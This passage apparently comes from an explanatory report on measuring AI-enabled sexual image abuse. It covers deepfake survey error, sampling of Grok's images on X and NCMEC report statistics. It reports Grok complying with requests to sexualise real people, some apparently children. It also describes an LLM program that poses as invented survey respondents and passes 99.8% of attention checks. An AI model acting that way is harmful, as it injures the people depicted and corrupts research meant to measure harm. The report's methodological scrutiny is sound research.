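In both adult surveys, more men than women reported being victims. In the 2023 survey, 1.6% of men and 0.7% of women said that someone had made a deepfake of them. The figures for threats were 1.6% and 0.8%. For sharing, they were 1.5% and 1.0%, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

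This seems to conflict with an earlier study of deepfake pornography online, which found that most of it depicted women. Umbach and colleagues suggest that different sampling methods may explain this, and give sexual extortion as an example. A survey would count a man who was blackmailed with a fake video as a victim, but a search of pornography sites would miss the video if the blackmailer never published it.

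According to Hedrih, perpetrators in the later survey also reported sharing deepfakes of men more often than of women (56% versus 41%). Their most common targets were current or former sexual partners. These answers are consistent with the victims' answers, but both come from the same survey and may share its errors.

Almost 87% of victims in the RMIT-led study reported at least one effect on their health and wellbeing, relationships, work or finances, according to Xinhua. With a prevalence of 7%, this implies that about 6% of adults in the three countries have had such an effect. Women reported more negative reactions than men, including fear for their safety and harm to their mental and physical health.

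Prevalence alone would therefore give a misleading idea of who suffers most. Men reported abuse at 2.7 times the rate of women. If the average case harmed a woman 2.7 times as much as a man, counting both severity and duration, the total burden on each sex would be about equal. If the difference were larger, women would bear more of the burden despite being a minority of the victims. A count of people who report "at least one impact" cannot show which sex bears more, because it treats a week of embarrassment the same as the loss of a job.

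Boys in the Australian survey were also more likely than girls to be targets when AI was involved, although girls experienced more online sexual victimisation overall. UNICEF Innocenti's *Through Children's Eyes* (2026) describes the effects of technology-facilitated abuse more broadly on children's schooling, relationships and everyday lives. These findings are associations, and some of the children may have had difficulties before the abuse began.

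The Australian survey also helps explain why so few cases become incident reports. Only 13.2% of victims had told a teacher, doctor, counsellor, police officer or helpline, fewer than the 18.7% who had told an AI system. These figures cover online sexual victimisation both with and without AI. In the earlier invented example of 10,000 private harms, a disclosure rate of 13.2% would cut the number that reach a database from 756 to about 200. However, 64% of the young victims in the 2021 study whose images someone had shared had talked about it, usually to a friend first.

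## How far can a survey be trusted when few people are affected?

In any survey, some victims answer "no" and some people who are not victims answer "yes". If a harm affects half the population, these mistakes may roughly cancel out. If it affects 1 person in 50, 49 people could wrongly say "yes" for every one who could wrongly say "no", so even a low false positive rate can distort the result.

### How false answers add up

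The observed rate is the share of respondents who answer "yes". It includes the victims whom the question detects and the other people whom it wrongly counts:

*observed rate = (prevalence × sensitivity) + ((1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)*

Suppose 2% of adults are victims, and a question has a sensitivity of 70% and a false positive rate of 1.5%. A survey of 10,000 people would then give these results:

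| | People | Answer "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | 200 | 140 (70%) |
| Everyone else | 9,800 | 147 (1.5%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 287 (2.9%) |

Just over half of the "yes" answers are false, even though 98.5% of non-victims answered correctly. These false answers make the observed rate too high, although the survey missed 30% of the victims. Findings about the "victims", such as their age or how the abuse affected them, would also be unreliable, because about half of the people counted as victims were not victims.

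### Working back to the true rate

Rearranging the equation gives the true prevalence:

*prevalence = (observed rate − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)*

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, (2.87% − 1.5%) ÷ (70% − 1.5%) gives 2%, the correct answer.

The correction requires both error rates, which the published deepfake surveys do not report. The next table shows how much this matters for the 2.2% that Umbach and colleagues found in 2023 and the 7% in the RMIT-led study of November 2026. It assumes a sensitivity of 70%.

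| Assumed false positive rate | Corrected prevalence if 2.2% say "yes" | Corrected prevalence if 7% say "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% | 10.0% |
| 0.5% | 2.4% | 9.4% |
| 1% | 1.7% | 8.7% |
| 1.5% | 1.0% | 8.0% |
| 2% | 0.3% | 7.4% |
| 2.5% | Below zero | 6.7% |
| 5% | Below zero | 3.1% |

The correction becomes unstable when the false positive rate is close to the observed rate. Raising the assumed false positive rate from 1% to 2% cuts the 2023 estimate by more than 80%, but the later survey's estimate by only about 15%. Sampling error also matters more. With a false positive rate of 1.5%, the correction changes the 2023 survey's confidence interval from 1.8%–2.6% to 0.4%–1.6%, so the upper end is nearly four times the lower end. A mistake about sensitivity matters less. Raising the assumed sensitivity from 50% to 90% only lowers the corrected 2023 estimate from 1.4% to 0.8%.

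If subtracting the assumed false positives leaves a negative prevalence, the assumed false positive rate is too high. The lowest rates in a survey can therefore limit how common false answers could be. In the survey by Umbach and colleagues, Belgium had the lowest rates of victimisation, down to 0.3% for one type of abuse. At most about 0.3% of Belgian respondents can have reported that type falsely, or perhaps 0.7% after allowing for chance. If respondents in the other countries answered as carefully, most of the 2.2% would be real. But the 2.2% combines three types of abuse, each with its own false answers. It also depends heavily on American respondents, and tests of American online panels are less reassuring.

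### Why surveys may count too many

The best-known dispute over false positives in surveys is about how often Americans use guns in self-defence. The criminologists Gary Kleck and Marc Gertz ran a telephone survey and estimated up to 2.5 million uses a year. According to *Defensive Gun Uses*, which analyses a later telephone survey, the US government's National Crime Victimization Survey implied 108,000. These figures correspond to roughly 1.3% and 0.06% of the country's adults, who numbered about 190 million at the time.

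David Hemenway, a public health researcher at Harvard, argued in 1997 that false answers could explain the higher estimate. If the true rate were close to zero, 13 false reports per 1,000 respondents would be enough to produce the estimate of 2.5 million. *Defensive Gun Uses* adds that false reports could inflate the estimate even if everyone who had really used a gun in self-defense kept quiet. Kleck and Gertz (1997) replied that Hemenway had no credible evidence of so many false reports. They also expected some people to hide real cases, because reporting one could mean admitting to having a gun illegally. Hemenway's arithmetic shows that false positives could account for the estimate, but confirming this would require measuring the false positive rate.

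Many online polls use "opt-in" panels, whose members sign up to answer surveys, usually for a small reward. *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls from Bogus Respondents* (2020), by the US polling organisation Pew Research Center, compared more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources and judged about 4% to 7% of respondents in the opt-in sources to be bogus. These people tended to choose positive answers instead of answering at random, which is especially damaging when a survey counts anyone who answers "yes" as a victim.

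In 2022, Pew Research Center asked opt-in respondents whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. The share who said yes was 12% among respondents under 30 and 24% among respondents who claimed to be Hispanic. The true share rounds to 0%. Pew suggests that some people claim to be Hispanic to get past screening questions and collect the reward.

False answers have also produced alarming headlines. In December 2023, a poll by The Economist and YouGov suggested that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. The result was almost certainly wrong, according to Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024). Good Authority reports that when Pew put the question to a panel it had recruited differently, very few young people denied the Holocaust. YouGov also supplied the respondents for the 2023 deepfake survey, which screened out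 bots, people who answered too fast and people who wrote nonsense, but such checks miss many bogus respondents.

Teenagers may give false answers as a joke. *An Exploratory Study about Inaccuracy and Invalidity in Adolescent Self-Report Surveys* (Fan et al., 2006) compared American pupils' answers to a school questionnaire with later interviews at home. About 250 of the pupils had said at school that they used an artificial limb, but almost none of them did. Teenagers are likely to joke in the same way when asked about fake nudes, particularly in a classroom. UNICEF's researchers surveyed children in their households, where they have less of an audience.

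AI can now answer surveys too. The political scientist Sean Westwood built a program that uses a language model to answer as an invented person, with consistent opinions and a plausible life history. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), Westwood reports that it passed 99.8% of attention checks, questions designed to catch bots and careless people. With invented people making up 10% of a victim survey's sample, an observed rate of 7% would fall to 6.3% if they all answered "no" and rise to 16.3% if they all answered "yes". Both deepfake surveys collected their data before Westwood's paper appeared, so this problem is likely to be worse for the next round.

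### Why surveys may count too few

For a survey to detect a case, the victim has to take part, know that the image exists, recognise that AI made it, and be willing to say so. If 80% of the remaining victims passed each step, the survey would detect only 41% of all victims.

Victims may avoid a survey about sexual abuse or stop partway through. Umbach and colleagues told people the topic at the start and let them leave at any time. Among people who qualified for the survey, Belgium had the lowest completion rate (71%) and Australia the highest (89%). Belgium also had the lowest rate of victimisation, and Australia the highest. This would happen if victims were more likely to drop out, though two countries are too few to establish a pattern. Online panels also exclude people who rarely use the internet, and a survey of adults can't measure harm to children.

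Victims can't report an image they have never heard of, however the survey question is worded. Victims in the Lancaster case were in this position before one of the boys posted to the wrong chat room.

Other victims know that an image exists but not how it was made, so the 2.2% in the 2023 survey doesn't include them. Only 28% of the survey's respondents knew even a little about deepfake pornography.

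Shame and fear also keep people quiet. An adult may still live with the person who made the image, and a child may worry that a parent will read the answer or take away their phone. Respondents in 2023 could choose "prefer not to answer". That is a sensible protection, but it means some victims may have completed the survey without being counted.

These omissions could outnumber the false positives. If the 2023 survey had a sensitivity of 41% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, the true prevalence would be 4.2%, nearly twice the published figure. With the earlier assumptions of 70% sensitivity and a 1.5% false positive rate, the true prevalence would be 1%.

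### Why did more men report abuse?

In the November 2026 study, 10.2% of men and 3.8% of women reported abuse. False answers cannot explain this gap if both sexes gave them at the same rate. A false positive rate of 3% for everyone would leave 7.2 points for men and 0.8 for women, a wider gap in relative terms. To explain the gap, men would have to give many more false answers than women, experience more abuse, or be more likely to recognise and report it.

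Sexual extortion might explain some of the gap, because the study counted threats to release AI-generated images. The 2023 survey also asked about threats to share intimate images of any kind. About 14.5% of adults across its ten countries had received one, and men were more likely than women to be victims, according to The New Daily (2024). Missing Perspectives' *‘Sextortion’* calls the difference slight and says that Nicola Henry, who led the research, suggested financial scams as a possible reason. A slight difference in extortion overall would not make men 2.7 times as likely to report AI-generated abuse, unless scammers use AI much more against men. The 2023 deepfake results do not point to extortion in particular either, since the difference between men and women was about as large for making deepfakes as for threatening to share them. But a scammer who makes a fake and then threatens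 to release it would add to both figures.

Men and women may also interpret the same events differently. According to Hedrih, people who shared sexual deepfakes most often said they did it for fun or as a joke. If a man's friends paste his face onto a naked body, he may report it even though it bothered him little. That would meet the study's definition, but it would be much milder than blackmail. Men may also be more likely to realise that AI was involved. In 2023 they were 1.9 times as likely as women to be "quite familiar" with deepfake pornography. But for recognition to explain the whole gap, the survey would have to detect men's cases 2.7 times as often as women's. It would do so if it detected 80% of men's cases and 30% of women's, which would imply that nearly 13% of each sex were victims.

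Careless or insincere answers could explain the whole gap only if men's false positive rate were about 6.4 percentage points higher than women's. If half the sample were men, these extra false answers would come from 3.2% of all respondents. Pew classed 4% to 7% of opt-in respondents as bogus. If this sample had a similar share, between about half and four-fifths of its bogus respondents would have to say they were men and answer "yes" to this question. That seems unlikely, but a smaller number could still explain part of the gap.

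Some respondents may have ticked "yes" to everything. Several of the groups that reported more victimisation, including men, were also more likely to say they had created, shared or threatened to share such images. In the extortion study, most perpetrators also said they had been victims. Indiscriminate ticking could explain this overlap, but so could retaliation, or friendship groups in which people make these images of each other. Almost 87% of victims reported some effect on their lives, but this does not rule out indiscriminate ticking, because someone who ticks every box would report effects too.

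Researchers could separate the explanations by collecting the following data.

| Possible explanation | What to ask | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Scammers target men | Who made the threat, and did they demand money? | The gap mostly disappears after removing scams by strangers |
| Men and women interpret events differently | Which of these invented cases would you report in this survey? | Men say they would report more of the same cases |
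| Men give more false answers | Have you done something impossible or extremely rare, such as qualifying to operate a nuclear submarine? | The gap mostly disappears after removing people who say "yes" |

### What better surveys would cost

The most direct remedy is to recruit people at random, for example by writing to randomly chosen addresses, instead of letting them sign up. In Pew's 2020 comparison, about 1% of respondents in the panels recruited by address were bogus. It is hard to join such a panel many times, though a member could still ask a chatbot to fill in the survey. But recruiting this way is expensive, and estimating a prevalence of 2% to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 people even in a simple random sample. Comparing men with women, or one age group with another, takes several times that.

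Attention checks are much cheaper but miss most bogus respondents. In the same study, 76% of them passed both an attention check and a test for answering too fast. Stricter screening can increase error by removing genuine respondents. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents* (2026) tested three screening methods and found that matching respondents to voter records had this effect.

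Interviewers can check "yes" answers with follow-up questions, such as when the abuse happened, how the victim found out and what the image showed. Suppose these questions expose 80% of the false answers in the example at the start of this section, but 10% of the true victims refuse to describe what happened. About 29 false answers and 126 true ones would remain, so the false share would fall from 51% to 19%. Some victims would find the questions distressing, and an interviewer who challenged their answers could add to their distress.

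The 2023 survey's sequence of questions was a milder version of this check. The National Crime Victimization Survey asks about self-defence only after people have said they were victims of a crime. In both surveys, the earlier questions reduce false positives but also exclude real victims who answer "no" to them.

Two other techniques are meant to make it safer to tell the truth. In a list experiment, researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One sees, say, four harmless statements, and the other sees the same four plus a sensitive one. Respondents report only how many of the statements are true of them. If the averages are 2.00 and 2.02, the difference gives an estimated prevalence of 2% for the sensitive statement. Nobody reveals which statements apply to them, unless all or none do.

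With randomised response, each person privately rolls a die. They say "yes" if it lands on one, say "no" if it lands on six, and answer honestly otherwise, so a "yes" reveals little about any individual. If 2% of people are victims and everyone follows the rules, 18% will say "yes". That is the one-sixth who roll a one, plus two-thirds of the 2%. Researchers can recover the prevalence by subtracting one-sixth from the share who say "yes" and dividing the result by two-thirds.

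Both techniques protect people by adding random noise, which is a serious problem when the harm is rare.

| Method | People needed to estimate a 2% prevalence to within half a percentage point |
|---|---|
| Direct question | About 3,000 |
| Randomised response, with the die above | About 51,000 |
| List experiment, if answers have a standard deviation of 1 | About 615,000 |

Randomised response and list experiments also don't remove false positives. A careless respondent may ignore the die or choose a higher number when the list is longer. *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research* (Höglinger and Diekmann, 2017) tested a popular form of randomised response by asking about things almost nobody has experienced, such as receiving an organ transplant, and found that the method produced a substantial number of false positives. These methods are better suited to measuring common behaviour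 that people hide than rare harms that some people falsely report.

In the network scale-up method, researchers ask people about their acquaintances instead of themselves. They first estimate how many people each respondent knows by asking how many they know in groups of known size. If nurses are 1% of the population and someone knows two, a rough estimate is that they know 200 people. Researchers average over many such groups, then ask how many of the respondent's acquaintances have experienced the harm. They divide the total number of cases by the total number of acquaintances.

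International Justice Mission, an anti-trafficking organisation, used this method in the Philippines with the University of Nottingham's Rights Lab. The researchers asked respondents in about 3,600 households about people they knew, because a direct question would have asked some parents to confess to a serious crime. Their study, *Scale of Harm* (2023), estimated that in 2022 adults sexually exploited nearly half a million children, roughly 1 in 100, to make images, videos or livestreams for paying customers.

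A hypothetical survey of 3,000 people shows how this could work for synthetic intimate images. If each respondent knows 200 people, the survey covers 600,000 relationships, though many will involve the same people. If the true prevalence is 2%, 12,000 of these relationships are with victims. If respondents know about the abuse in only 5% of those 12,000, they will report 600 cases. Dividing 600 by 600,000 gives 0.1%, and dividing that by 5% gives the correct 2%. But if the researchers wrongly believe that respondents know about 10% of cases, their estimate will be 1%. False rumours would raise the estimate, and one untrue report for every 50 respondents would add 60 cases, or 10%.

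Unlike a survey of victims, the method can detect a fake nude even if the girl in the picture doesn't know it exists, because classmates who have seen it can report it. Researchers can estimate how much acquaintances know by asking identified victims how many people they have told, but that doesn't work for victims who are unaware of the image. For those victims, researchers would have to find out how many people the maker showed it to, and only the maker and those people could tell them.

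## What can be learned by sampling content on a platform?

Researchers can estimate the number of harmful images on a platform without depending on what victims know or will admit. They draw images at random from everything posted there, judge each one, and multiply the harmful share by the total number of images. Grok's public replies on X around the turn of 2026 were an unusually good opportunity to use this method, and three teams had examined them by late January.

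### Three samples of Grok's images

The estimate of 3 million sexualised images comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted in 11 days. With the help of AI software, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to the results table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Each image in the sample stood for about 231 on X:

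*12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million*

The same calculation turned 101 sexualised images of people who looked like children into an estimate of 23,338.

In the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images Grok posted on X in nine days, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. They counted only images of women, running two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to judge whether the picture was sexual. The 4.4 million total came from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days.

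In an earlier study for AI Forensics, a European non-profit, *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images generated for about 8,500 users and used Google's Gemini model to describe the people in them. Of these images, 53% showed someone in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini, and 2% showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. Bouchaud did not use these shares to estimate the total number of such images, and warned that the collection was not exhaustive.

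| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Conger and colleagues | Bouchaud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 8 January | 31 December to 8 January (images analysed: 1 to 7 January) | 25 December to 1 January |
| What counted | Photorealistic people in sexual positions, underwear or swimwear, or with sexual fluids | Sexual images containing women | People in minimal attire |
| Sampling | 20,000 at random from about 4.6 million | 525,000, selection method not stated | 20,000 with no filter for content, not described as random |
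| Classifier | AI software, with some human review | Two AI models, with a selection checked by hand | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with 100 images checked by hand |
| Result | 65%, about 3 million | At least 41%, about 1.8 million | 53%, no total |

Much of the difference between 65% and 41% comes from what the teams counted. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women. If that also held for the Center's images, counting only women would lower its 65% to about 53%, halfway to 41%. The rest of the difference is probably due to a stricter definition of "sexual" behind the 41% figure. The Center's definition, quoted in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, includes any photorealistic person in swimwear, so an ordinary-looking beach picture would count.

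The figure of 6,700 images an hour mentioned earlier supports the general scale of the Times's and the Center's estimates. According to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), the researcher Genevieve Oh reached it by counting sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images on Grok's account over 24 hours in early January. That is about 160,000 a day, compared with daily averages of 200,000 from the Times's estimate and 273,000 from the Center's. Given how much the definitions differ, agreement to within a factor of two is fairly reassuring.

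### Why a bigger sample would not help

Chance had very little effect on the Center's 65%. With a sample of 20,000, the standard error is 0.34 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is 64.3% to 65.6%, or 2.97 to 3.03 million images. The gap between the Center's share and the Times's is about 36 times the interval's margin of error.

Mistakes by the software could also distort the estimate more than chance variation in the sample. If the software caught every sexualised image but wrongly flagged 10% of the others, the correction from the previous section would lower the estimated share to 61%, which is 180,000 fewer images. Sampling ten times as many images would cut the margin of error by two-thirds but would not reduce this error.

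How researchers choose images matters more than how many. The investigative group CIR collected about 1,640 image requests during one hour on 7 January, and found that 98% of the requests about women were sexualised. But it had searched for particular keywords, so this share partly reflects which keywords it chose. CIR's *Grok'd* acknowledges this selection bias and attributes it to restrictions on X's data interface. Researchers can use the collection to learn what users typed, such as the many near-identical prompts to remove clothing, but not to estimate what share of all Grok's images were abusive.

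### How half a percent could produce 23,000 children

The estimate for children is much less reliable because it depends on 101 images. Sampling error alone gives it a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and a low false positive rate could account for the whole estimate. If none of the 20,000 sampled images showed a sexualised child but the software wrongly flagged 0.5% of them, it would flag 100 images. Scaling up would then give about 23,000, almost exactly the published figure. The same error rate would hardly change the estimate for all sexualised images, because 0.5% of the 7,005 images that the Center did not class as sexualised is 35, or 0.2% of the sample.

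Age is also easy to misjudge in these pictures. Gemini put the median age of the women in Bouchaud's sample at 22.5, which means many of them looked only a few years over 18. If the Center's software had mistaken 1 in 130 sexualised adults for a child, that alone would have produced all 101 cases.

Human review can remove such errors, and the Center did some. A spokesperson described the sample as "manually reviewed" in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*, and MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) also mentions manual review. Neither gives the number of images people checked or how often they overruled the software.

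Staff appear to have looked at the 101 images individually. The Center counted only people "clearly under the age of 18", according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, and described several of the pictures, including a schoolgirl's selfie that a user had altered to put her in a bikini. *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research* (Gilmour, 2026) reports that the Center also found 29 of the 101 still public on 15 January. If people confirmed all 101, the false positives in this example cannot explain the estimate. The estimate would then more likely be too low, because reviewers would not see children the software had missed and would leave out teenagers who could pass for adults.

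The 2% that Gemini identified in Bouchaud's sample comes to about 400 images of people who appeared to be 18 or younger, but not necessarily in minimal attire. Bouchaud reviewed these images and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire. That is 0.15% of the sample, less than a third of the Center's 0.5%. The difference is too large to be chance, but the Center used a broader definition of "sexualised" and most of its images were probably from January, after the surge began. Bouchaud's other manual check, of 100 images, was a reasonable test of the 53% but far too small to test the figures for children, since at the Center's rate 100 images would contain an average of 0.5 cases.

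The Center's 23,338 is also not an estimate of the amount of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), because a sexualised image of a child is not necessarily criminal. In early January the Internet Watch Foundation, which classifies CSAM in Britain, found topless images of girls aged 11 to 13 on the dark web that users had allegedly made with Grok. Bloomberg's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk’s Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that the foundation classed these images as clearly illegal but had found nothing from Grok on X that was.

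### What changed when people checked every flag

A later study, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), measured how much human review matters. It used about 2 million public conversations with Grok, collected between 19 February and 27 March 2026, after X had restricted the feature. Ten accounts opened Grok's replies page at random times and saved the 20 or so most recent conversations each time. This sample is close to random, but it gives less weight to busy periods because each visit collects about 20 conversations no matter how many Grok is having.

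Grok had made an image in 51,477 of the conversations, and the images were still available in 50,041. An AI model, Qwen3.5, flagged 2,643 of these as cases in which a user asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied. One researcher then reviewed every flagged conversation and rejected 1,117, leaving 1,526. This review lowered the estimated share of such conversations from 5.3% to 3%. Qwen3.5 had wrongly flagged only about 2.3% of the conversations that were not confirmed as abuse, but because abuse was rare, these mistakes made up 42% of its flags.

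Reviewing the flags can't reveal cases that the software missed. To look for those, three researchers judged a separate test sample of 100 flagged and 100 unflagged conversations. They report that the software detected more than 98% of true cases, which in a sample of this size means it missed about one. Fontana and colleagues conclude that the software probably missed few cases. But the 100 unflagged conversations represented more than 47,000. If the software missed one case in every 100 of those, that would add about 470 cases and raise the estimated share from 3% to 4%. Because this estimate rests on only one miss, the number of missed cases could be from about a dozen to more than 2,500.

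The 1,436 conversations with missing images add more uncertainty, since X may have removed some of the images for being abusive. If it removed all of them for that reason, the confirmed share would be 5.8%. The people judging the test sample also sometimes disagreed about whether a picture showed a real person or was intimate, scoring about 0.73 on the usual measure of agreement.

The 65% figure from January and the 3% figure from the spring measure different things, so they don't show a fall. The Center counted any realistic picture of someone in swimwear, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted only cases with an explicit request to sexualise a real person. Better evidence of a fall comes from AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), which reports that the share of images showing people in minimal attire dropped from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January.

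### What the January estimates leave out

None of the three January estimates measured consent. The Center did not examine prompts or original photographs, so it could not tell whether an image was an altered picture of a real person or a picture of an invented one, whether a real person had agreed to it, or whether the original was already sexualised. Some later accounts dropped these qualifications and described the images in ways the Center's sample could not support. The OECD monitor's AI-written summary calls all 3 million images "non-consensual". The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (June 2026) summarised news reports as describing millions of "sexually explicit deepfakes of real and identifiable individuals".

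Fontana and colleagues used the wording of requests as a proxy for consent. In 57 of their 1,526 cases, the user wrote as though they were the person in the picture, and in the other 1,469 the user referred to someone else. Leaving out the 57 lowers the share only from 3.05% to 2.94%. The proxy can be wrong in both directions, because a user can pretend to be the person shown or can have a friend's permission to use their picture.

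None of the three estimated the number of victims or views, either. The 3 million images would depict 300,000 people if each person appeared ten times on average, or 30,000 if each appeared 100 times on average. Repeated targeting did happen. Bouchaud quotes five requests under a single post, including one to put the person in an SS uniform and another to put her in "a tiny black bikini". Public accounts make perpetrators easier to count than victims. In the spring sample, 839 users were responsible for the 1,526 cases, and nine of those users were responsible for a fifth of the cases.

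The samples also exclude images that people made privately on Grok's own website and app. Separately from its sample of posts on X, AI Forensics looked at 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Its brief does not explain how it chose the conversations, so they cannot be used to estimate how common such content is. The fall on X in January may partly reflect users moving to the website or app, where the restrictions on X did not apply.

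### What X could measure

X could fill several of these gaps from its own records. It could measure exposure by sampling views instead of images, so that a picture with a thousand views is a thousand times as likely to be picked as a picture with one. If 3% of Grok's images were abusive and each got five times as many views as a non-abusive one, about 13% of views would be of abusive images. X would still need to sample images to count the fake nudes that few people see.

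A stratified sample measures rare content much more efficiently than a simple random one. Software divides the images into a small group that may contain the harm and a large group that probably doesn't. People then review a random sample from each group, and each group's result counts in proportion to its size. In this invented example, reviewers check 20,000 images, the same number as in the Center's sample, for sexualised depictions of children.

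| | Images on the platform | Images people review | Cases they confirm | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by software | 60,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Not flagged | 4,540,000 | 17,000 | 2 | About 530 |
| Total | 4,600,000 | 20,000 | 1,002 | About 20,500 |

The margin of error is about 1,200 images either way. A simple random sample of 20,000 would contain only about 90 cases and have a margin of about 4,300. Sampling the unflagged images also provides an estimate of what the software misses. The spring study's 100 unflagged conversations were too few to provide one. Reviewing unflagged images takes time but should be less distressing, since reviewers would find almost nothing. Fontana and colleagues had one person review the 2,643 flagged conversations to limit how many people saw disturbing material. A platform with trained moderators could have two people judge each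 image and publish how often they disagreed.

X also has the original photographs and a record of who posted them. It could check whether the person requesting an edit had posted the photograph, which would be a better proxy for consent than the wording of the request. It could roughly estimate how many people the edits depict by grouping them by original photograph.

### Who can get the data

Outside researchers need X's cooperation for most of this, and X has often refused it. Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give qualifying researchers access to publicly available data for studying systemic risks. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, applied in June 2025 for data to help it find accounts promoting nudify apps. X replied that the application failed to show a link to the risks listed in the law. According to Marsh,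 in *Sexualized images on X*, X had used identical text to reject many other requests. AlgorithmWatch complained in July and later emailed staff, but received no answer.

Other companies were more helpful. Marsh, who leads AlgorithmWatch's technology research, found it relatively easy to get data from Apple's and Google's app stores. Meta also provided access, but its rules were burdensome, and some made it harder to report the violations researchers found.

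At the end of 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. X also turned down a request from Fontana and colleagues late that year. They went ahead with their ten accounts in February 2026 and acknowledge that this probably broke X's rules. Collecting data without permission carries a legal risk. Elon Musk, who owns X, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over earlier research into hate speech on the platform. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending when the Center published its Grok estimate.

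Counting views or studying deleted images would require non-public data. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to request such data under Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act. They apply through a national regulator, which vets them and can require the platform to provide the data. This could give researchers much of the data X holds on Grok's public posts. But in January 2026 AI Forensics noted that the Act did not cover Grok's website and apps, so it would not entitle even vetted researchers to data on the images people make there in private.

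## What do hotline reports, complaints and download figures count?

Hotlines receive some of the images that outside researchers cannot sample, and some victims of AI-assisted fraud complain to the police. The totals of these reports and complaints often count something close to the harm rather than the harm itself, such as a company ticking a box on a form or a victim mentioning AI. They look firmer than survey estimates because each unit is a real record.

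### A million reports without an AI-generated image

US companies that become aware of suspected CSAM on their services must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) through its CyberTipline. Reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*.

The surge first became public in mid-2025. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* (2025) reported a rise in the half-year count from 6,835 to 440,419. The New York Times, working from a total of 485,000, ran a headline saying that AI-generated images of abuse were flooding the internet. About 380,000 of those reports came from Amazon. In January 2026, Bloomberg found that they came from Amazon checking its AI training data against a database of known abuse images. Amazon said that none of its reports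 concerned AI-generated material.

Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that the reporting form has a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". NCMEC's technical documentation reserves the label for files that the reporting company believes are AI-generated, but companies also tick it for real abuse images in training data, text prompts that ask for CSAM, and attempts to upload an existing image. Amazon had set its software to flag weak matches, which it said produced "a high percentage of false positives", so many of its reports may not have concerned CSAM at all. NCMEC couldn't check, because Amazon did not send the files. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon said in its defence that it had told NCMEC in 2024 that the reports would not contain enough information to act on.

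NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks down the full-year total.

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 | Share of 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1,100,000 | 73% |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | 12,000 | 0.8% |
| Users altering CSAM files with AI tools, without a text prompt | 145,000 | 9.7% |
| Users uploading images with text prompts to try to generate CSAM | 30,000 | 2% |
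| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 | 0.5% |
| Other uses of AI, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 | 0.2% |
| A link to AI, but too little information to say what | 133,000 | 8.9% |

(The rows add up to 1.43 million. Rounding in the two largest figures could explain the difference.)

Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024, so its increase of about 1.07 million accounts for three-quarters of the surge. The part due to newly generated images is much harder to determine. Only 7,000 reports clearly involve AI-generated CSAM. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 182,000 reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" it, but four-fifths of these are the reports of altered files without a prompt. NCMEC elsewhere describes the same category as using AI to "engage or alter" a file, so it is unclear how often a new image resulted. If all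 182,000 reports and all 133,000 unexplained reports involved a new image, the total would be 315,000, or 21% of the 1.5 million.

Leaving Amazon out, AI-linked reports rose from somewhere between 36,000 and 67,000 in 2024 to about 400,000 in 2025, according to a breakdown that NCMEC published in March. Amazon's scans don't explain this increase, though some of it could come from companies looking harder. Pfefferkorn's conclusion in January that "there never was a massive increase in AI-CSAM" therefore looks too strong.

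A count of files is more informative than a count of ticked boxes. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while companies had flagged only about 11,000. Even if all 158,000 had arrived in 2025, they would be 0.3% of the 55.7 million images and videos that companies submitted that year. The true share could be higher, because staff don't label every file and may miss convincing fakes. File counts also reflect circulation, not only production, because many files are duplicates. Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos in 2025 were unique.

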